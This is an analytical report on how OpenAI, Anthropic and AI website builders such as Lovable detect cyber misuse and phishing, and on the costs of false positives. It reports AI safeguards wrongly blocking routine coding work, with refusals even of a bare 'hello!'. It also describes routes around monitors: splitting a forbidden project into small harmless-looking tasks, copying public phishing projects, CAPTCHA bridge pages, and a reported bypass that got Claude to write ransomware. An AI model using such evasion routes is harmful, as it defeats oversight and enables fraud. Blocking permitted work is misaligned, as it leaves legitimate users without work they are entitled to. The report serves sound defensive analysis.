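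The final assumption, that one task in 10,000 is disallowed, is an invented figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains one of the few public figures that come near it. OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the newer model regenerate the last reply, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9899% would comply with its policy on non-violent wrongdoing, which leaves about 100 violations in a million. This matches the assumed rate, but the comparison is loose because OpenAI's figure counts replies rather than tasks, comes from a general-purpose model, and leaves out every disallowed request that the model refused.

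### One request through the system

Suppose a developer asks GPT-5.3-Codex for a working exploit against a VPN server, which a company's staff use to connect from home. The topical classifier identifies the request as cyber-related and passes it to the reasoner, which classifies it as high-risk dual use. Meanwhile, the model may give a partial answer that omits the most dangerous details, as OpenAI trained it to do.

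OpenAI also counts the flag against the developer's account. In March, it said it had used such user-level signals to decide whose traffic to send to GPT-5.2. Harmless requests from a developer with enough flags might therefore have gone to the older model too.

Some users had to discover the transfer themselves. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a paying user reported that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different on the afternoon of 12 February. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. At the time, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed rerouting alerts, though OpenAI promised to add them to its other interfaces within days. A participant in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted what appears to be a company notice with the same promise, and complained that "your choice is not really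 your choice".

The developer could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security professionals verify their identity and companies apply for whole teams. It supports work such as penetration testing, vulnerability assessment and reverse-engineering malware, much as Anthropic's verification programme does for Claude. At launch, logged-in users had the advanced capabilities by default, and only those who often did high-risk work needed to verify. Verified members are still monitored, and those who keep asking for help with harmful actions can lose their place in the programme.

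If the flags continue, OpenAI analyses the account automatically and, in some high-risk cases, has a person review it. The company weighs how much harm the activity could do and what the user seems to intend. It may then issue a warning, restrict access to the advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI lists the reasoner's low precision among the remaining risks because false alarms also fill the review queue and can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

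### A wrong transfer against a wrong block

A developer can carry on with a weaker model after a wrong transfer, but a wrong block stops the work, possibly while an agent is halfway through changing a set of files. The developer then has to rephrase the request, switch to another tool or wait for support.

If the 500 false flags in the two-stage example each fell on a different developer, and each wrong transfer wasted ten minutes, the developers would lose about 83 hours in total. If each flag instead led to a week without access, they would lose nearly ten years.

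Unlike a block, a transfer may escape the user's notice. If GPT-5.2 reviews a program for security flaws but the user thinks GPT-5.3-Codex did, the user may trust the review too much. A visible notice mostly solves this problem, so the missing notices in February made mistaken transfers more harmful than necessary.

Transfers also protect less. An attacker who gets GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex still has a capable assistant, and perhaps one that isn't much weaker. In Irregular's tests, which OpenAI reports, GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded in 100% of runs on simulated network attacks and 80% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 86% and 72% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular ran the two models in different software, so these results don't show that the older model was better at hacking. Even so, the transfer looks like a weak defence against someone who already knows what to do.

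OpenAI abandoned transfers for cyber requests within a month. When it released GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March, it introduced blocks on individual messages for some customers. For organisations with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI doesn't keep, a classifier blocks each message with high-risk cyber content unless the organisation has joined Trusted Access. For other customers, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and later action against malicious users. This division makes sense if OpenAI can't investigate content it hasn't stored, but customers with zero data retention may face more interruptions as a result. OpenAI kept the taxonomy and both stages of the monitor, and the GPT-5.4 card gives no new recall or precision figures for them.

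### Complaints about routine work

Many of the complaints concern work with no obvious link to hacking. In February 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor that offers OpenAI's models, reported repeated flags on requests to restart Python bots, stop local processes and inspect a small database, all on the user's own machine. The message gave the reason as "potential high-risk cybersecurity activity" and suggested a less sensitive prompt. A second user reported the same problem. The word "bot" may have contributed, since it also refers to the hijacked machines in a botnet, but nobody has confirmed this.

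*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, lists defensive work that triggered warnings: reviewing how a program stores its passwords, assessing a published flaw in a software library, and writing a fuzz harness, which feeds a program random input to find bugs. Developers saw a warning that their conversations had several flags for possible cybersecurity risk. Responses slowed down, and in the worst cases Codex stopped working on the task.

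*The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026), an earlier post, describes similar reports on Codex's public issue tracker between May and July, including some from game designers. It also traces one group of errors to a faulty change in the prompt of Guardian, a safety check in the command-line tool. After the change, on 9 July, Guardian treated ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as attempts to steal data. Prompted monitors are easy to revise, but badly worded revisions also reach users quickly.

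None of this gives a false-positive rate, because the people who complain are a small and unrepresentative group, and outsiders can't check what else they asked for. OpenAI wrote in its Codex documentation that it expected the transfers to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but gave no number.

In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop permitted tasks, including some that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. The company expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Its main remedies have been better calibration and wider trusted access. Trusted access helps penetration testers, but it makes less sense for someone who only wanted to restart a bot.

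### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra's monitor still has a topical classifier and a safety reasoner, plus a layer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6.

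OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a layer of activation classifiers, which read patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes, much like the probes that Google DeepMind developed for Gemini. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or ends the reply. A false alarm at the first step causes a short wait, and the system wrongly blocks a reply only if both checks make a mistake. OpenAI uses this pause for higher-risk cases. It also runs activation classifiers alongside the older topical classifier on all conversations, and a flag from either sends the content to the reasoner. That should raise recall, but it also gives the reasoner more false alarms to remove.

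How a request is handled now also depends more on the account. For accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, Astra refuses most dual-use work it would normally help with, and the monitors take in more context. This could help against decomposition, which the company had called under-studied in February. But a user whose account is wrongly labeled high-risk will get more refusals and may not know why.

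The monitor's test set for Astra mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want it to catch, and synthetic examples. OpenAI reports that the reasoner did about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. Like the February figures, this result comes from selected hard cases.

OpenAI compared how often Astra completed several kinds of security work under its normal safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, the current form of trusted access for defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, under normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. These results combine the model's refusals with the monitor's blocks, so they don't isolate the monitor's errors, but they show that the default system stops nearly all work of these kinds,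 even when the person asking has permission to do it.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes harsher consequences for software that uses the company's models through the API. Once suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to its cyber models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. It can cut off a single end user, after warnings and human review, if the customer labels each user's traffic with an identifier. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. To regain access before a seven-day period ends, customers have to contact support. When OpenAI added the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, it rated both as High and gave them the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 models rather than Astra's.

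### Whether the monitor covers a dark web marketplace

OpenAI's taxonomy does not cover illicit trade. Its definition of harmful actions requires unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems. Code for an online cocaine marketplace falls outside this definition because the site runs on its owner's server, its buyers and sellers use it willingly, and its listings, escrow and cryptocurrency payments don't attack other systems. The code doesn't fit the dual-use categories either, since features such as escrow are not hacking techniques.

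The topical classifier might still pass the project to the reasoner, because hosting a site on Tor involves anonymity and encryption. The reasoner should then match it to no category and allow the response. That would be correct under the taxonomy but a false negative under the usage policy, which forbids the project. Astra's monitor also covers biological and chemical risks, but not ordinary drug sales.

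The case is more complicated if the goods are cyber tools. A request from the owner for Codex to write ransomware to sell on the site clearly falls under harmful actions. If the owner only asks for a page to list ransomware that others supply, it is less clear whether the request falls under that category. The page may help a criminal reach customers, but it need not contain any malicious code.

OpenAI has to rely on other safeguards to stop such a project, mainly the model's refusals and the company's general abuse detection, which in 2025 included the disallowed task monitor. Refusals seem to have improved. On a set of difficult conversations about non-violent illicit behaviour, GPT-5.4 Thinking avoided disallowed output every time, compared with 92.3% of the time for GPT-5.2 Thinking. However, those tests use conversations, so they are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a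 user building a marketplace through small coding tasks.

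## Anthropic's real-time blocks in Claude Code and the complaints about them

In February 2026, while OpenAI was sending suspicious Codex traffic to a weaker model, Anthropic was preparing to block such traffic. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company described new detectors for cyber misuse and warned that the company might start blocking malicious traffic in real time. They expected this to "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". By early April, Claude Code users were running into the blocks.

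### What Anthropic blocks and how it detects it

As of July 2026, Anthropic's help page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the blocked work into two categories. Prohibited use covers activities with little or no legitimate defensive purpose, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. High-risk dual use covers work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and building attack tools. Anthropic blocks both by default, but security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to have the dual-use block lifted.

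Anthropic published a longer list for the more capable Fable 5. The prohibited category includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software, because Anthropic judges that they help attackers far more than defenders. The two milder categories are low-risk dual use and benign use. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and the classifiers deliberately block a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin. Benign use includes debugging, log analysis and incident response, and blocking it is a false positive even by Anthropic's own standard.

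The detectors that Carlini and colleagues describe are probes, like those Google DeepMind built for Gemini. Anthropic also describes a two-stage design, much like OpenAI's, in a post on its general classifier research. The security company NeuralTrust says that Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, uses such a design for cyber requests. A probe screens all traffic, and a trained language model checks the conversations the probe flags.

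What the user sees depends on the model. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces the error message that stopped Helton's work in Claude Code in April. The message links to the verification form and offers three ways to continue: edit the last message, start a new session, or switch to the older Claude Sonnet 4. With Fable 5, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

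### The complaints from April to September

The first reports came from people doing work that Anthropic had reason to block. In early April, PiunikaWeb reported, Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit-development sessions and got the same error each time. Exploit development is high-risk dual-use work, so the classifier probably didn't block Becker by mistake, even if his purpose was defensive. Others said that tasks that had worked days earlier now failed. More strangely, Claude Code stopped with an error when a developer named Theo asked it to analyse its own source code.

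More complaints followed the release of Opus 4.7, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) dates to 16 April. Helton had asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically at certain points. Attackers can use these scripts to run code unnoticed, and Helton writes about attack techniques, so the classifier may have responded to a real connection to security. That wouldn't explain a report on the Cursor forum, *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), in which a user was blocked when asking to change a flag from true to false or to write "Hello, world!". SC Media, citing The Register, reports that work on computational biology and security teaching materials was also blocked.

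Users began to compile the reports. The best-documented list is by yurukusa (2026), in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, who ties each kind of complaint to an issue on Claude Code's public tracker:

- issue 64405: installing firmware on the user's own circuit boards;
- issue 61185: routine audit commands on a server;
- issue 63751: making the user's own software more secure;
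- issue 62071: a session that stayed blocked after the first error.

These are individual users' accounts, as summarized by yurukusa. Yurukusa also sells a monthly digest of Claude Code problems, so the list may make these problems seem more widespread than they are. On a companion page, yurukusa counts more than 25 such issues filed between 18 and 27 May, but the tracker's software had grouped some of them as duplicates.

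Fable 5 drew more complaints in June. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that routine incident response and basic forensics had fallen back to Opus 4.8 during his first tests. Anthropic's list for Fable 5, published after the model's relaunch, classes incident response as benign. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a refusal in a session where the only input was "hello!". The headline is misleading because the 5% figure covers fallbacks of every kind.

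Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of US export controls. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access on 1 July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It accepted these false positives to block a technique that, by its own account, exposed no unique capability, since every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

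Anthropic has since loosened the blocks. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September, can search source code for vulnerabilities. Joseph Perla, a company founder, told Axios that his users already wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### What the published figures measure

Like the complaints about Codex, these complaints show that false positives happen, but not how often. According to yurukusa, The Register found two or three reports a month in mid-2025 and more than 30 in April 2026. Publicity alone could have raised the April count.

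Anthropic did give one absolute figure for Fable 5. CSO reports that fallbacks to Opus 4.8 occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure combines correct and mistaken fallbacks, and an average over all users is a poor guide to the rate for any one group. If 3% of sessions involved security work and all of them triggered a fallback, the total could still be under 5%, even though an analyst like Lee would be interrupted in every session.

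Results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, show how much the rate depends on the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and that Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those it took over. The combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the test isn't a sample of ordinary coding and some of the diversions may not have concerned cybersecurity.

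The later figures are comparisons with Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. These figures suggest that Fable 5.1 would have more interventions than Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also says the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

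Part of the reduction comes from a change in the rules. Suppose that 30 of those 100 interventions had stopped searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Once Anthropic allows such searches, those 30 disappear even if the classifier is no more accurate. The classifier then has to avoid only 30 of the other 70 to reach the 60% reduction. Users benefit either way, but a 60% reduction in interventions doesn't mean the classifier's error rate fell by 60%.

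For comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic, or about 3,800 refusals per million requests, for an earlier system that did not target cyber misuse specifically. The paper treats this rate, together with a 23% increase in computation, as an obstacle to practical use.

### Why a mistaken block costs more in a long session

A long agent session gives the monitor more chances to make a mistake. If one check in 1,000 wrongly triggers a block and the errors are independent, a chat with ten checks has a 1% chance of being interrupted, while an agent session with 500 checks has a 39% chance. Real errors probably cluster in projects that look security-related, so fewer sessions would be affected, but some developers would be blocked repeatedly.

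A mistaken block also does more damage in an agent session than in a chat, where the user can usually rephrase the question. An agent three hours into a large change has worked out which files depend on each other, which fixes failed and what remains to be done. The edited files stay on disk, but a new session starts without that knowledge, and the half-changed program may not run. If the block comes during an unattended overnight run, work stops until the developer wakes up. seconds0, who tested Fable 5 on biology and medicine questions, warns that when several agents work together, an error in one can halt the session that started that agent.

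Users also pay for tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge. yurukusa complains that users pay twice, once for the blocked work and again to rebuild the session. But the tokens probably cost less than the developer's lost time. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, loading 200,000 tokens of files and notes into a new session costs $2. Repeating the model's reasoning costs more, at $50 per million output tokens, but an hour of a developer's time will often cost more than either.

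Several users report that a block persists after the request that caused it. PiunikaWeb describes simple follow-up messages failing because of earlier content in the conversation, and yurukusa describes sessions in which even "ok" fails. The usual explanation is that the flagged text stays in the conversation. This is plausible, because an agent resends the conversation to the model at every step, and a classifier that checks all of it will process the same text again. The error message that Helton received also supports this explanation, since it recommends starting a new session, which would make little difference if only the newest message mattered.

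yurukusa also claims that the classifier becomes more sensitive as security terms accumulate. The evidence for this is weaker. In issue 61185, one command had printed a 17,000-line blocklist, and that output could have caused the block by itself. Accumulated text can't explain the refusal of "hello!" either, since that session contained no files or tool output. Users can check their own case by replacing the last message with something harmless. If the replacement fails too, but works in a new session, earlier text is probably responsible.

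### Whether the blocks hinder defence

Becker argues that the blocks stop the wrong people. He says serious attackers run models on their own machines and would not waste a secret vulnerability by typing it into Anthropic's service. If he is right, the blocks mostly affect defenders.

The argument is strongest for skilled attackers who already have something to hide, and weaker for someone who can't write an exploit and wants Claude to supply the skill. Attackers seem to use AI, though it is hard to know which models. Helton quotes the chief executive of Vercel, a web-hosting company breached in April, who strongly suspected that AI had significantly accelerated the intrusion.

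Anthropic responds that the same work helps both attackers and defenders, and it sets different limits on finding flaws and exploiting them. It accepts that publicly reporting vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, so for Fable 5 it aimed to block vulnerability discovery only when other widely available models would miss the flaw. It blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can turn a public vulnerability report, or the patch that fixes a flaw, into a working attack.

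This distinction is sensible, but it hinders defenders, who may need an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. The Amazon case also shows that a block provides little protection when weaker models can do the same work. Anthropic told Axios in June that it had started conservatively and was working to improve the safeguards. The new permission to search source code partly supports this claim, but Fable 5.1 still sends penetration testing, exploit generation and scans of compiled programs to an Opus model.

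### What identity verification solves

Until October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program had one level of access. Anthropic now offers three levels for its newer Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | organisations and individuals | no default limit |
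| Red Team Access | authorised penetration testing, attack tools, exploit development | organisations | up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations, after a review with the US government | up to 25 |

Some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and anything the user says is malicious. Anthropic's list of these activities is incomplete and doesn't mention the servers that attackers use to control hijacked machines, so it is less clear whether those are forbidden in every tier too. Fable 5's classifiers blocked them outright, although red teams, which imitate attackers to test a client's defences, also use them.

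Verification provides evidence that isn't in the request itself. Suppose attackers send 5% of the exploit requests from unverified accounts but only 0.1% of those from verified teams. Blocking 1,000 unverified requests would stop 50 from attackers and 950 from lawful users, while blocking 1,000 verified requests would stop one from an attacker and 999 from lawful users. The case for blocking is therefore much weaker for verified teams, even when the requests are identical.

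Helton compares the programme to know-your-customer rules, which require banks to verify who holds an account, learn what that customer normally does and watch risky customers more closely. He found the vetting in April less than robust. Anthropic approved him within days for dual-use work but still prohibited ransomware. He then published a screenshot that he says shows Claude Code writing ransomware anyway. The screenshot suggests that verified users can get past a block that Anthropic says verification never lifts, but it doesn't establish that the ransomware worked or how often the block fails.

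The checks are now stricter. Individuals need government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Established testing firms need proof such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic also requires multi-factor authentication and short-lived access keys, which make it harder for a thief to use a verified account.

Verifying who someone is doesn't show whose server they are attacking. In-house red teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but that promise isn't evidence about a particular target. Anthropic also can't count on the model to notice a false claim. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Mythos 5.1, which is available to verified users, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. These gaps help explain why the programme normally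 requires customers to let Anthropic keep their data. If a verified user turns out to be an attacker, investigators need a record of what that person asked for.

Verification also leaves out some legitimate users. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, which doesn't include exploit development. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It aims to process Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but says it is currently missing that target because of high demand. Approved users may still be blocked by mistake.

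The programme does least for people whose work is unrelated to security, and only a more accurate classifier would help them. For example, the Cursor user who wanted to change a flag has no security work to describe in an application, and shouldn't need any.

### Whether Anthropic would catch a dark web marketplace

The marketplace from the Codex example would probably pass Anthropic's cyber classifiers because it doesn't attack anyone's system, which is also why it falls outside OpenAI's taxonomy. Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5 don't mention illicit marketplaces, and they leave general financial and cryptocurrency crimes out of scope. They do cover "bulletproof" hosting, which such a site might use and whose providers ignore complaints about illegal content.

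The cyber safeguards might block the criminologist's crawler, which is for a lawful study of drug markets, while letting through the code for a drug market. Anthropic classes dark web research as low-risk dual use, the category in which Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests.

One of Anthropic's separate classifiers may cover illicit trade, but the company doesn't specify which topics its classifiers block. The other safeguards are Claude's refusals and the later analysis of misuse patterns. Claude would probably refuse a blunt request for a site where vendors can list cocaine. If the user requested the same site in small, harmless-looking parts, Anthropic might have to rely on the later analysis, and the marketplace could already be open by then.

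## Website builders that check for fraudulent sites

An AI website builder turns a written description into a working site and usually hosts it. The company that runs the builder can therefore inspect the finished site as well as the request, which the provider of a coding assistant can't do once a user runs the code elsewhere. A fraudulent site can have the same parts as a lawful one and be disallowed only because of its purpose, a problem much like the one posed by the dark web marketplace.

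A fake shop is the closest parallel. *Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes using one prompt to create a convincing imitation of Walmart's online store with Lovable, a popular website builder. The site had product listings and a checkout, as any online shop does, so the useful evidence of fraud was Walmart's name on a site that Walmart didn't run.

Witts (2025) notes in *Hackers Are Vibe Coding Phishing Websites To Steal Credentials* that investors valued Lovable at $1.8 billion eight months after its launch. Its safeguards seem to have lagged behind its growth, judging by what two security companies found in 2025.

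### What Guardio and Proofpoint found

In April 2025, researchers at Guardio Labs posed as a novice criminal and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable to help steal Microsoft passwords through a text message linking to a fake login page (*VibeScamming*, 2025). They followed the same script with each product, starting with a plain request and moving on to excuses such as ethical hacking. They awarded points for how much each product helped, then converted the totals to a scale on which 10 means highly resistant to abuse. ChatGPT scored 8, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8, according to The Hacker News (2025).

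Lovable built the login page at the first request and put it online immediately. It refused to send the text messages or store the stolen passwords, but it left the page up and provided the password storage when the researchers asked again later. The early refusal suggests that its model could recognise the purpose of the project. A separate monitor could have taken the page down in response to that refusal.

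Lovable was the only website builder in the test, and it got 19 of the 20 points for help with hosting because it hosts every project automatically. Its low rank therefore partly reflects a feature that is useful to honest users as well as criminals. The script also contains no permitted requests, so, like OpenAI's malware tests, it can't show whether a product refuses too often.

*Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing*, an August 2025 report from the email security company Proofpoint, describes the same kind of abuse in real attacks. The company reports detecting tens of thousands of Lovable web addresses as threats each month since February. One campaign sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. A smaller one imitated UPS and sent victims' card details to a Telegram channel.

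The UPS site came from a public Lovable project that anyone could copy and change with a prompt. Someone who copies such a project doesn't have to describe the fraud, because the files already contain it. A prompt check may receive only a request for a different logo.

In several other campaigns, the Lovable page showed visitors only a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and sent those who solved it to a fake login page hosted elsewhere. Trend Micro, another security company, counted 52 sites with fake CAPTCHAs on the hosting service Vercel, 43 on Lovable and three on Netlify. These counts don't show which service had the highest rate of abuse, because Trend Micro gives no totals for lawful sites.

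All these companies sell protection against the threats they describe, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming cases. But Lovable confirmed part of Proofpoint's report. It matched the findings to phishing sites its staff had already discovered and to some new ones, and took down a cluster of hundreds of domains that week.

### What a builder can check at each stage

A builder can check the user's request, the code it generates and the live site. The table shows what evidence each usually provides.

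| Evidence | Request | Generated code | Live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied brand | if the user names it or uploads a screenshot | names, logos and layout | the same, plus the web address |
| Password or card form | if the user mentions it | yes | yes |
| Where submitted data goes | rarely | usually, including code that runs on the server | only if the visitor's browser sends it there directly |
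| Redirect to another site | rarely | usually | if the scanner gets past any CAPTCHA |
| Complaints from victims | no | no | yes |

Copied brands can be hard to detect. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models imitate the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo. Software found the brand's name on 84.4% of the pages but its logo on only 18.2%. A scanner that compares logos would miss most of these pages. Searching for names would catch far more, but it would also flag news articles and shops that accept PayPal. These results may not apply to website builders, which the researchers did not test. Guardio found that one builder, Lovable, copied Microsoft's branding closely.

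A password form on an imitation of a well-known brand is stronger evidence, though a web-design student might make one as an exercise. Where the form sends the password usually shows whether the site is fraudulent. A small business may have good reason to send enquiries from its contact form to Telegram, but hardly any lawful site would send visitors' passwords there.

The builder has an advantage over outside scanners because it can read the code that runs on the server. An outside scanner can see what leaves the visitor's browser but can't follow the data after it reaches the site. Checking where data goes still won't catch every disallowed site. In Ji and colleagues' tests, only 38.7% of the pages that displayed properly could capture and store a password, and the most common fault was a failure to save the data. A scanner that submitted a test password and looked for a stolen copy would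 pass many of the broken pages. Missing them does little harm until the user asks the builder to fix the fault, so the check needs to run again after each change.

The security company Netcraft looks for leftover to-do lists and emojis in a site's code as signs that AI wrote it, according to the University of Virginia's *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers*. Netcraft has identified 100,000 AI-generated sites imitating almost 200 brands. These signs can help an outsider find AI-made fakes, but they don't help a website builder detect fraud, because its lawful sites have them too.

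TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* mentions that Lovable also offers a free security scan before publication. The scan looks for weaknesses that would let someone break into the site, so a phishing site without those weaknesses could pass.

### Lovable's checks and its published counts

Lovable told Proofpoint that in July 2025 it introduced a monitor that tries to detect malicious projects as users write their prompts, and a daily automated scan of published projects. In *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security*, Andriushchenko (2025), Lovable's head of security, writes that the company checks all content against more than a dozen of its own policies and blocks what it flags as malware, phishing or impersonation. These automated checks blocked about 1,000 projects a day, and Lovable's staff had also taken down more than 300 sites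 in the two weeks before the article.

These two numbers don't establish what share of violations Lovable's automated checks caught. At 1,000 a day, Lovable would have blocked 14,000 projects in those two weeks, which is 98% of the combined total of blocks and removals. But the 14,000 includes an unknown number of mistaken blocks, and one determined fraudster may account for many blocked projects. The 300 removals include only the sites that staff found.

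Two invented monitors show how little the daily count reveals. Each checks 100,000 projects and blocks 1,000.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent projects submitted | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent projects blocked | 900 | 500 |
| Permitted projects blocked | 100 | 500 |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |

To distinguish them, Lovable would have to review a sample of the blocked projects and estimate how many fraudulent projects it let through. Lovable compared Proofpoint's list with its own, which gave it a starting point for the estimate, but neither company published how many of the sites were new to Lovable. Even with that number, the estimate would be rough, because Proofpoint finds sites through email and would miss those that criminals advertise elsewhere.

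Most of the campaigns in Proofpoint's report ran between February and June, before Lovable's new checks existed, and the latest began in late July. The campaigns show why Lovable needed the checks, but they are very little evidence of how well the checks worked. Some press coverage still treated the findings as evidence that the checks had failed. SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* reported that malicious sites had increased despite them.

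### The cost of checking later

A scan of published sites can catch fraudulent sites that a prompt check misses, but those sites may defraud people before the scan runs. Suppose users try to build 100 fraudulent sites. The prompt check blocks 60, and a daily scan finds 25 of the other 40, which raises recall from 60% to 85%. If users publish evenly throughout the day, those 25 sites stay online for an average of 12 hours before the scan finds them. The remaining 15 stay online until someone reports them.

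Twelve hours can be long enough to do serious damage, since a criminal can prepare the messages in advance and send them as soon as the site is up. Scanning each site when it is published would remove most of the delay. It could also spare some honest users a refusal, because if nobody else can open a draft, the builder can let an ambiguous request go ahead and decide when the user tries to publish. In Guardio's test, Lovable put the page online immediately and so lost this advantage.

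Lovable has since hired Guardio, which had criticized it, to do this kind of scan. Guardio announced that its detection engine scans every Lovable site as the user publishes it, including "bridge pages" that conceal illicit activity. Guardio says this lets Lovable remove malicious sites before visitors reach them, while CTech's *Vibe coding unicorn Lovable and Israel's Guardio partner* says the system blocks scams before they go live. The difference matters because a site could defraud visitors even if it were live for only minutes. Guardio claims that the partnership is preventing millions of harmful visits but doesn't explain how it counted them, and it now has a commercial reason to present Lovable's protection as effective.

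A fraudulent site can stay online for more than a year if nobody catches it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that on 16 October 2026 the security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and applications. Twenty-nine showed signs of having been built with DeepSite, the platform's own AI website builder. Users had published 23 of the 42 more than a year earlier and only three in the previous three months.

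These ages show that Hugging Face missed some phishing pages for a very long time, but not how long such a page typically lasts there. A search on a single day will find nearly every page that stays up for a year but almost none that the platform removes within hours. Aikido would have found the same 42 pages even if Hugging Face had quickly removed hundreds of others. Aikido also had no visitor data, so it couldn't tell how many people had entered a password.

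Of the 42 pages, 25 sent stolen data to Telegram, 11 to the chat service Discord and six to online form services. Aikido recommends that platforms screen for new pages that collect logins and forward them to messaging services. That rule would probably have caught most of these pages with few false alarms. It would not catch a Lovable page that only redirects visitors, because such a page collects no login.

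### What has changed in 2026

By March 2026, Lovable listed more than 20 policies on its security page, up from more than a dozen. It said it blocked "a large number" of malicious prompts, which is even less informative than the figure of 1,000 projects a day. More policies may mean that the monitor covers more kinds of fraud, but they don't show that it detects any one kind more often.

Some sites still got through. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported in May that the security company RedAccess had found phishing sites built with Lovable that imitated Bank of America, FedEx, Trader Joe's and McDonald's. Lovable said it had started reviewing and removing them. Some may be older than the prompt check, but the daily scan is supposed to cover everything users have published. The sites therefore look like false negatives of the scan, though neither company said how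 many there were or how long they had been up.

Builders still rely on outsiders to report what the automated checks miss. Lovable's *Phishing/Fraud Report* page asks for the address of the fraudulent site, any screenshots and the legitimate site it imitates. Replit, which also lets users build software with AI, has a reporting feature that sends complaints to its staff. A report from the imitated company can show whether that company approved the site, which a scan of the code cannot.

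A dark web marketplace would largely escape these later checks. Its owner would probably host it as an onion site outside the builder's control, so the builder could inspect the code while generating it but couldn't scan or remove the finished site. The builder would also get few complaints because, unlike a bank targeted by a fake login page, the buyers and sellers in a drug market want the site to stay up.

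## Misuse that Anthropic found afterwards, and what went unseen

A review after the fact can cover a user's whole history and compare many accounts, but by then the user has the code. Anthropic published two methods for this kind of review, in December 2024 and February 2025, and has since described many of the cases its investigators found.

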